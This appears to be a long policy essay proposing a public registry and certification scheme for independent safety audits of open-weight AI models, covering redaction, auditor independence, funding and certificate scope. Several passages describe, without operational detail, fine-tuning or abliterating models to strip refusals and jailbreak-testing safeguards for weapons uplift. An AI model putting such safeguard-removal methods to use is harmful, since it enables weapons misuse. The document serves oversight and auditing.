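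An auditor who finds that a modified copy of Heron can help someone make a biological weapon has to warn the public without helping anyone make one. The public entry could list the affected files, the general subject, the attacker's budget, the success rate and how well people do without the model. It could leave out the questions and answers, the training examples, and any unusual technique that made the attack work.

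CAISI did something similar with GLM-5.2. It published how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and how detailed the answers were, but not the questions themselves. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish general hazards and evaluation methods, but share attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. They argue that openness made software safer by helping people find and fix flaws. This argument is weaker for open weights because the developer can't fix the copies people already have, but users can still switch models or add defences.

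Even a bare score could help an attacker choose a model, but how much this matters depends on what the score measures. Many companies need to know how well a model can hack, and skilled attackers can run the tests themselves, so exact hacking scores seem worth publishing. Far fewer people need a precise ranking of models by their usefulness for biological weapons, so the registry could publish a broad range for each model and give the exact score to governments and qualified testers.

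Secrecy can also hide poor work. An arrangement between Anthropic and METR partly addresses this. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, METR will publish its own risk assessments of the company, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, though it still decides what belongs in each category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

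A registry could adopt the fixed categories and the right to comment, but leave decisions about redactions to the auditor and the registry's staff. A developer has less claim to control redactions when the auditor used only published weights. Each redaction should have a stated category and a contact through whom another qualified auditor can ask to see the material.

The auditor could also prove later that nobody had altered the withheld material. This would adapt Tang's escrow idea to test results:

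1. The auditor puts the prompts, answers and scoring notes in one file, along with a long random number.
2. The auditor calculates the file's hash and publishes it in the record.
3. A trusted reviewer who later receives the file calculates the hash again. If it matches, the file hasn't changed.

The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the hash. The method can't show that the auditor included every answer, so a second auditor would still need to repeat some of the tests.

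Developers may also want to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. This is reasonable before an open-weight release, when the developer can still change the model. After release, the record could show the date the auditor told the developer about a finding and the reason for any delay in publishing it.

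### Corrections and disputes

Each record needs a unique identifier so that people correcting it can agree on which record they mean. *Building Trust* (2024), an earlier paper by the Red Hat group, proposed that a neutral body assign a "Common Flaws and Exposures" number to a safety hazard once a reporter and the developer had confirmed that the hazard was real. No such body existed by 2025, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggested that companies assign their own AI Safety Hazard numbers, such as ASH-2025-0023. They admit that this could cause confusion, since two companies could use the same number for different hazards.

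A safety registry could avoid the overlap by including a code for the auditor in each identifier, much as GCVE does for software flaws. The identifiers would refer to tests, so nobody would have to agree first that a hazard was real.

If CAISI found that it had used the wrong setting for ExploitBench, it could file a new version with the corrected score, the date and the reason. The registry would show the new version first but keep the old one. An append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them, would stop either the auditor or the registry from quietly replacing a number. Companies that had relied on the first score could then see when it changed.

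Developers should be able to reply to a record but not delete it. For instance, Z.ai might object that a tester had used an unsuitable system prompt. The registry could attach the objection and mark the record as disputed, as CVE does, while another auditor reran the test with both the tester's prompt and the one Z.ai prefers. If the prompt made a large difference, both results would be worth keeping, since users may choose either prompt.

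Open weights make such reruns easier, but the results may not match exactly, because models often choose words partly at random. Suppose the first tester got harmful answers in 37 of 100 attempts and a second tester got 29. The standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{100} + \frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{100}} \approx 0.066$$

The 8-percentage-point gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If the second tester got 5 harmful answers, the gap would be about six times its standard error. The registry should then ask both testers to compare their files and settings before either accuses the other of a mistake.

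A test may be faulty because its scoring program has a bug or because its questions have leaked into models' training data, which the Open Source Model Safety Index lists on Manifund as its main risk. If every record identifies the exact test version, the registry can find and flag all the affected results the same day. Auditors can then rerun the tests that matter most. If a record turns out to be worthless, the registry should withdraw it but keep its identifier and add a note explaining why, so that anyone who follows an old reference finds the explanation.

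## Who would run the audits and who would pay

An auditor would have to download each model, run the tests and sign the record, and few people do this work for a living. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the non-profits and government institutes specialising in it had only a few hundred full-time staff for the leading AI systems. A registry would have to share those people among dozens of new open-weight models a year and fund their work. If developers paid, an auditor who depended on one for the next contract would have a reason to be lenient.

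### Four kinds of auditor

Government institutes, non-profits, commercial laboratories and academic groups all test AI models already. The comparison below is rough, and individual organisations differ a lot.

| | Independence | Skill | Security clearance | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Free of developers, but not of politics | Strong on hacking and weapons | Yes | Days to weeks, but officials can delay publication | Up to tens of millions of dollars a year in taxes |
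| Non-profits | Depends on donors and often on developers' goodwill | Deep but narrow | Seldom | Days to weeks | Donations and fees |
| Commercial laboratories | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Strong on ordinary security, less so on AI | Some staff | Fast for a paying client | Market rates |
| Academic groups | Usually good, though some researchers hold shares in AI companies | Broad but uneven | Seldom | Slow | Low |

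Security clearance matters most for biological and nuclear weapons, where some of the knowledge is secret and the test questions can themselves be dangerous. Government institutes have an advantage there. UK AISI also has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception.

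A government can withhold its test results, though. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security opinion article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to reach a decision.

Non-profits can act without waiting for a minister, but few can cover every subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the subjects it can't cover itself, much as Apertus's developers brought in separate bodies for hacking and weapons. Commercial security firms could be among those specialists. They have long experience of breaking into clients' systems with permission, but much less experience of testing what a modified model will do.

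Universities may be the largest untapped supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme that would train professors, post-docs and graduate students to work on audits for extra income. A university group may be too slow to test a model in the week of its release, but it could repeat someone else's test six months later because the released weights won't have changed.

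The registry could use several kinds of auditor, much as CVE spreads its work among hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Government institutes could test for weapons risks, non-profits and companies could do most first tests, and universities could recheck some of those tests.

### What an auditor can do without permission

Published weights give an outsider everything about the model itself and very little about how the developer made it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a useful way to describe this. They divide an evaluator's access into the model, information about the model, and time, and then propose three overall levels:

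- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. This might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. This might suit a release that is much more capable than the last one.
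- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all the inner workings and fine-tune the model. This might suit a dramatic jump in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

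Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has AL3-level access to it, which closed developers rarely give even to government testers. But using that access takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits each the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, and fine-tuning needs more. Many university groups couldn't test a model that large without donated or rented machines.

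The same auditor may have no more information than AL1 provides. The auditor can't tell from the weights whether the developer removed biology papers from the training data, or whether the training data included the test questions. The auditor also can't tell which internal safety tests the model failed before the developer settled on the published version.

Time is the most awkward problem. An auditor can study a published model for years, but nothing the auditor finds can stop its release. Testing before release requires a copy from the developer, and developers of closed models have often allowed little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their longest category for access time is more than 20 business days.

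Companies usually object to deeper access because someone might steal the weights or work out how they built the model. A developer that plans to publish the weights next month has much less to lose by sharing them with an auditor now. It might still worry about an early leak, and its training data and methods would remain trade secrets. Even so, three or four weeks with the final weights seems a modest request to make of an open-weight developer.

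### Assurance levels made for companies

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence each one justifies, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit at a higher level relies less on the company's own claims. The cost estimates come from Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and likely cost | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could still miss |
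|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
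| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A few existing assessments reach AAL-1. Nobody can yet audit at either of the two highest levels, and AAL-4 would require methods like those used to verify arms-control treaties.

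An audit of downloaded weights alone doesn't fit any level on this scale. Someone testing GLM-5.2 from a download has the model access of AAL-3, but lacks the organisation chart, staff interviews and written statements that come with AAL-1. Calling such a test "AAL-1" would understate what the auditor learned about the model and imply knowledge of the company that the auditor didn't have. The registry would be clearer if it reported Charnock and colleagues' three aspects separately, for example "full access to the weights, no information from the developer, 30 days, starting after release".

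Brundage and colleagues have good reasons for auditing whole companies. A developer may use a more dangerous model internally than the one it offers the public, or it may quietly change a model's filters after the audit. But neither problem affects a hospital that has downloaded one model file and runs it behind its own filters. The hospital needs to know about that file and about its own set-up, which an audit of the developer wouldn't cover.

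A company audit would help more with the decision to publish, which an open-weight developer can make only once. An auditor who interviews staff and reads meeting minutes could find out whether anyone had the authority to delay the release, or whether managers ignored a failed test. Even a cheap audit of that decision alone could be useful, and much of the rest of the AAL scheme could wait.

### Keeping auditors honest

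Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company. Audit firms would disclose their financial ties, avoid relying heavily on one client, and keep audits separate from consulting. In other industries, the limit for a single client is often 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI auditors, who might struggle to stay under it because there are so few leading AI companies.

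The proposed rules would also require a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. But because many of the best testers used to work for developers, the rules would let people who recently left a developer join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

To enforce such rules, they want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The AI version would be a non-profit that could pay more than the government does, and the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would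 hold a significant share of the board seats, and several governments might appoint members.

A PCAOB-style body would also work well for open-weight models because it needs authority over auditors, not developers. It could discipline a careless tester of Kimi K3 without any authority over Moonshot. It could also inspect audits cheaply. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit, and publishing the weights gives the second auditor the same access to the model.

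The PCAOB didn't change the basic arrangement in financial auditing, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it. Brundage and colleagues think AI audits should be funded another way before the industry grows much further. They list insurers, regulators' funds, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work.

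### A test of who pays, in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, a court had required certain factories there to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured a factory's pollution on three visits and sent the results to the regulator.

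The system already had many of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. Even so, auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit cost roughly $430 to $850, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

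The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $960 per factory, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent experts, mostly from engineering colleges, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
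- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the experts'. The most accurate third earned about $1,120 per factory and the least accurate about $740.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The pattern was especially clear for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors hired by the factories reported 73% of these readings as just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the experts found only 19% there. Under the new rules, the auditors reported 39% in the top quarter and the experts found 14%, so some bias probably remained.

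Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Average pollution at the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

The new rules were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat visits, and the fee was almost twice what factories normally paid. The experiment covered medium-sized polluters and small audit firms. Duflo and colleagues' companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), suggests that the changes would matter less for larger institutions with more of a reputation to protect. About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit in the first year, and many of them went unpunished.

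The factories also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. A registry has no such power, so better audits might not lead developers to make safer models. In a second part of the experiment, government inspectors visited some factories more than twice as often as others and issued more warnings, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

The Gujarat study's finding about auditors' honesty seems more likely to apply to AI audits than the rest of its results. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. 3ie, the non-profit that helped fund the Gujarat study, later wrote that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

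Gujarat's hardest reform was taking away factory owners' choice of auditor, which required a regulator's backing because owners can keep auditors out. The same reform would be easy for open-weight models, because a registry can assign any qualified auditor to a downloaded model and the developer can't refuse. Repeat tests are also easier because a published model file stays the same, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day.

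Repeating the tests behind a fifth of the reports would be reasonable. If an auditor falsified a quarter of its reports, and repeat tests always exposed the falsification, the chance of catching the auditor would be 5% per report (25% × 20%), about 40% after ten reports and 64% after twenty. That might deter a firm that expected to stay in business, but not one hired for a single job, so the registry should check new auditors more often.

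### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

When an auditor needs the developer's cooperation, the developer usually sets the terms. OpenAI published its terms in September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The document sets out four areas to assess and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*).

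Much of OpenAI's proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of some activity well enough. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether its staff kept to the conditions. Assessors would divide the work by expertise. They would get grey-box access to test whether safeguards survive jailbreaks, and permission to test how agents behave around access controls under realistic conditions. The stated aim is for assessors to challenge the company's assumptions and "reach their own conclusions". Developers could ask for redactions, as well as the time for repairs mentioned in the previous section.

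Brundage and colleagues had already warned that in such arrangements, an assessor who wants access to the next model may soften criticism of the current one, even if the contract promises independence. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and widen an audit when something looks wrong, but here the company chose the areas to be assessed. Grey-box access also gives an assessor less than anyone gets by downloading an open-weight model.

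OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation should disclose, including the system tested, the methods for bringing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results, but it leaves out who paid for the evaluation. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of American and British testing organisations, does require evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

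OpenAI's terms are still better than a secret contract, because outsiders can see what an assessor has agreed to. Terms like these wouldn't bind an auditor who used only published weights, because that auditor has no contract with the developer.

### State laws on private verifiers

California has gone furthest towards officially recognizing private AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria for that status and the procedures for suspending or removing it by January 2028.

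No organisation has the status yet because the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and under the law no developer has to hire a verifier.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation also represented among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A much stronger early version would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later version with a state commission that would write minimum and advanced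 safety standards. Legislators removed the commission and those standards on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called a California-only system premature.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct "covered" audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that this bill also became weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

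A registry of open-weight audits could use California's list of verifiers as one sign of competence, but the two laws do little to keep auditors independent. SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the auditor market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The company can still hire a more lenient auditor next time, which is the problem the Gujarat experiment addressed. SB 813 also defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably doesn't cover a researcher who tests downloaded weights for a public report. That would spare volunteers a registration fee that could discourage them.

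Virginia has only ordered a study. Its governor approved HB 797 in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). A legislative commission will examine whether a framework for verifiers is feasible, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

OpenAI wants Congress to go further than either state. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. These would include independent assessments of the most advanced systems, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026).

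### What it would cost

Just Security's article estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. It gives no breakdown, so it's hard to tell how much would go to open-weight models. The figure is plausible compared with UK AISI's £66 million, but both institutes do many things besides filing safety reports.

A registry that only commissioned audits could be much cheaper. The RAND review described earlier covered 37 open-weight model families released over 16 months, or about 28 a year. An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so testing every family once would cost about $8 million to $17 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the audits would bring the total to between $10 million and $20 million.

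These numbers could be too high or too low. Auditors of open weights wouldn't have to spend time negotiating access, and a weak model needs only a light test. But the AAL-1 price doesn't include attempts to modify the weights, and tests with human volunteers would add a lot to the cost. Many families also contain several models of different sizes. The registry would also need its own staff to check reports and handle disputes.

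Derivatives would have to be limited to automated tests. The Open Source Model Safety Index, the one-person project from the previous section, requested $13,400 to test 10 to 15 models, or about $900 to $1,300 each, excluding salaries. At that price, testing the 20 most popular derivatives of all 28 families would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year. The tests could show which derivatives warrant a full audit, though they would not replace one.

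Without a shared fund, companies may pay for the same work many times over. According to Just Security, Microsoft states that it hasn't evaluated the models on its platform that it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves safety testing to the customer. If 200 customers each spent $50,000 checking the same model, they would spend $10 million in total, and probably none would publish the results. One public audit at $500,000 would be better and cheaper, but each customer would prefer to let the others pay for it.

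A levy on companies that host open-weight models could fund the audits. If hosts earned $2 billion a year from such models, a 1% levy would raise $20 million. The money would go into a shared fund, so no host could choose a lenient auditor for a model it had invested in. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they would cover only the models their customers use. Donations could start the registry sooner than either, but they are a poor way to fund records that have to last for decades. Government funding can also falter, as it did in 2025, when CVE nearly closed.

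### Developers who are abroad, tiny or unwilling

Charging the developer, as researchers in Gujarat proposed charging factories, works badly for the models that most need testing, because many of the strongest open-weight developers are in China, where an American or European levy can't easily reach them. The levy could instead fall on large companies that host the models, which are easier to find. Moonshot already relies on this in its Kimi K3 licence, which requires businesses that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with it. A levy could use a similar threshold to spare small hosts.

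Funding wouldn't solve every problem with auditing foreign developers. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese law restricts the transfer of some data abroad, while American rules can block deals that give certain countries access to AI technology. A foreign auditor who wanted to examine Moonshot's training data might therefore need a Chinese partner to do it in China. Testing the published weights doesn't require a local partner, so foreign models should at least get that part of an audit.

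A student who uploads a fine-tuned model shouldn't have to pay anything for an audit, let alone $300,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a basic audit could discourage small start-ups from launching products. The fund should pay, and the registry should decide what to test based on how capable and how popular a model is. The registry would list most small projects as unaudited. If one suddenly reached a million downloads, the registry could commission a test that week.

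An unwilling developer can withhold training data, internal results and early copies, but not the published model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. For an open-weight model, the auditor could complete the tests, list what the developer refused to provide, and mark as unverified any claim that depends on the withheld material.

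The developer might also threaten to sue, perhaps over the model's licence or an unflattering result. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and Brundage and colleagues worry that legal risk could keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems. The fund should cover the legal costs of auditors who followed the registry's rules, because otherwise developers could stop unwelcome audits by threatening a lawsuit.

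## What a certificate could promise and when it should lapse

An auditor who issues a certificate goes further than one who only publishes test results. The certifier vouches that, within certain limits, nobody can make the model more dangerous than the standard allows. A CVE record, by contrast, identifies a defect, and one working demonstration proves that the defect exists.

A single successful attack within the certificate's stated limits disproves it, as with any claim about worst-case risk. Failed attacks only make the claim more believable. Before anyone can test it, the certifier has to specify the attack budget, the maximum allowed harm and how harm is measured. A certificate that simply calls a model "safe" specifies none of these.

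Any useful certificate needs an end date because it is partly a prediction. A cautious certifier could say only that "this file passed this test in March", which will always be true, but the buyer wants to know whether to run the model in June.

### Three certification systems

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire. Insurers funded its early work because they were paying for the fire damage. UL tests samples of a product, such as a toaster, against a written safety standard. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on identical products, and UL's inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that the products still match the samples.

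Comparing hashes shows whether a copy of the model weights is identical to the certified version, and it is more reliable than a check by inspectors. But UL's standards mostly cover ordinary use and foreseeable accidents, not deliberate misuse such as rewiring a toaster to start a fire.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, assumes an attacker. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the threats, the product's defences and the exact configuration under evaluation. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. The assurance levels, traditionally numbered 1 to 7, grade how thoroughly the evaluators looked, not how secure the product is, so a product with modest security claims can have a high level. The EU's version, according to the text on Lexaris, matches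 five grades of vulnerability analysis to its own assurance levels.

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Accredited private laboratories test a module, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews their reports and issues the certificates, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). Each certificate names a version of the module and the environments in which the laboratory tested it, and stays active for five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells US federal agencies to treat unvalidated encryption as providing no protection.

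### When the product changes

All three systems limit the certificate to what the testers examined, but they handle changes differently.

| System | What happens when the product changes | The same rule for a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| UL | The manufacturer reports design changes, and UL decides whether to retest. UL doesn't vouch for a product that someone alters after it leaves the factory, unless it examines the altered product | No cover until someone tests the derivative |
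| Common Criteria | The new version loses cover. The developer can submit an analysis of the change to regain it | Whoever made the derivative explains what changed and why the claim still holds |
| FIPS 140 | The new version needs revalidation, by a route that depends on the type of change | New weights need a new validation, and a new server environment may need a shorter test |

A Common Criteria certificate for version 1.0 of a product doesn't apply to version 1.0.1, according to *What happens when a certified product changes?* from the standard's users' forum (CCUF). To bring the new version under the certificate, the developer has to write an impact analysis. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what that analysis must contain.

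The older FIPS 140-2 rules used the amount of change as a guide. According to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), a module needed the equivalent of a new validation if more than 30% of its security-relevant parts had changed. A threshold like this would work badly for models, because a narrow edit such as abliteration can matter far more than compressing the whole file.

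A more sensible rule would depend on the claim. Suppose a certifier vouches that Heron, the invented base model from earlier sections, refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests. Any fine-tuning could weaken those refusals, so the certificate should cover only the exact file, as under FIPS 140. Now suppose the certifier vouches that nobody with $5,000 can turn Heron into a capable weapons adviser. That claim already covers modifications such as a customer's $800 fine-tuning of Heron on its service records or a hobbyist's compression of the file. This kind of claim therefore extends to cheap derivatives, though only as a judgement, since the auditor never tested those copies.

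If strict rules about versions mean that a fix invalidates the certificate, customers may keep running the certified version with the flaw in it. FIPS 140-2 dealt with this through a faster route for patches to vulnerabilities on the CVE list. According to atsec, the programme waived its own fee for these patches and left the certificate's expiry date unchanged. A model certifier could do the same for a corrected version, with a short retest and the original expiry date.

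Slow reviews cause a similar problem. The cryptographic module for the Go programming language entered review in December 2025 and was still under review in February, when its maintainers were preparing a later version for certification (Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026)). Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after Kimi K3, so a certificate for K3 that took six months would have arrived after many users had switched to the newer model.

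### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with the CE mark that European law requires. Its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implant's design file in 2004. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a different silicone gel from the one in the file. The gel was an irritant, and the implants were at risk of rupturing early. A criminal investigation traced the fraud back to October 2002.

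TÜV Rheinland had checked documents and procedures. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that the company made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never had the implants inspected (Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017)). PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

PIP's purchasing records showed that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, agreed that this mismatch should have led to an unannounced visit and that the certifier was at fault.

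In 2017 the EU's highest court found that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017)). In 2021 a French appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety. It rejected another 6,205, nearly a third of the total, because their documents didn't show that they had the certified model of breast implant (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). The Cour de cassation later sent damages in part of this litigation back for another court to decide, because the appeal judges had blamed the certifier for implants that PIP made before the fraud began. A separate group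 of 13 women received awards averaging €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

A certificate for an AI developer's safety procedures would have the same weakness as PIP's, because the developer could show an auditor excellent training records and then publish a different file. Testing the published file and recording its hash removes that weakness. When an auditor downloads the weights from the public page without telling the developer, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, the download is equivalent to an unannounced visit. The 6,205 rejected claims also illustrate a risk for buyers. A company that didn't keep the hash of the model it ran might be unable to prove that a certificate had ever covered that model.

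Unannounced inspections remain contested. After the scandal, the European Commission recommended them at least every three years, and the EU wrote the idea into its new medical device law. *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband, says the Commission now proposes to abolish most unannounced inspections and that the European Parliament's health committee was due to vote on the reform on 3 December. The association's members earn money from inspections, so it has an interest in the outcome.

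### Website seals that marked the worse sites

PIP deceived its certifier, but a certificate can also fail without deception, because the wrong companies apply for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites displayed to show that they respected customers' privacy. He compared the member list of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with results from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads.

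Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites, so seeing it should have made a visitor more suspicious.

Edelman disclosed that he advised SiteAdvisor, whose tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for a privacy seal. After giving an address to Maxmoolah, a certified site, the testers received 485 emails a week. The mismatch makes the study a weaker check on whether TRUSTe followed its own standard, but it shows how far that standard was from what visitors cared about. Complex sites also have more ways to fail an automated test, but the difference between certified and uncertified sites remained, though smaller, when Edelman looked only at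 sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe's seal became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006. Edelman argues that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which made it valuable to dubious sites. TRUSTe earned a fee only for sites it certified. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change.

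TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and replied that 12% of applicants failed and that all successful ones had to make changes first. Both statements could be true and still be weak evidence that certificate holders are safe, because that also depends on who applies. Suppose a test passes 95% of acceptable applicants and 20% of dangerous ones. If a tenth of the applicants are dangerous, about 2% of certificate holders will be. If half are dangerous, about 17% will be, with the same test. The FTC (2015) later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing.

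BBBOnLine, a rival with stricter checks, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites among 287, but the number is too small to show that its seal was reliably a good sign. Its checks were also slow, and the programme closed to new applicants after too few sites joined.

A model registry has an advantage over both companies because it can test popular models without waiting for anyone to apply. This removes the self-selection, provided the registry also publishes failures. Self-selection could return if only developers who request a certificate get one.

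### Two certificates for Heron

Suppose an auditor has finished the tests of Heron described earlier. The most dangerous copy completed 6% of the laboratory-planning tasks when the auditor spent $5,000 on modifying it, and 8% at $25,000. The developer would probably like a certificate along these lines:

> Heron is certified safe for release. Independent experts have confirmed that its safeguards prevent it from helping anyone to create a biological weapon.

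A certifier could defend this one instead:

> This certificate applies to the Heron files whose hashes appear in the attached record. Tests ended on 28 February 2027. The auditors had public tools, two weeks and up to $25,000 of computing, and produced no copy that completed more than 20% of version 3 of the laboratory-planning test. The highest-scoring copy completed 24 of 300 fresh tasks. In our judgement, a skilled developer with public tools, two weeks and $5,000 could not exceed 20%. The certificate covers no other hazard. It expires on 30 November 2027.

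The limited certificate separates what the auditors observed from what the certifier concludes. Readers can accept the observation and still doubt the conclusion. Later discoveries would affect the two drafts very differently:

| Later discovery | Broad certificate | Limited certificate |
|---|---|---|
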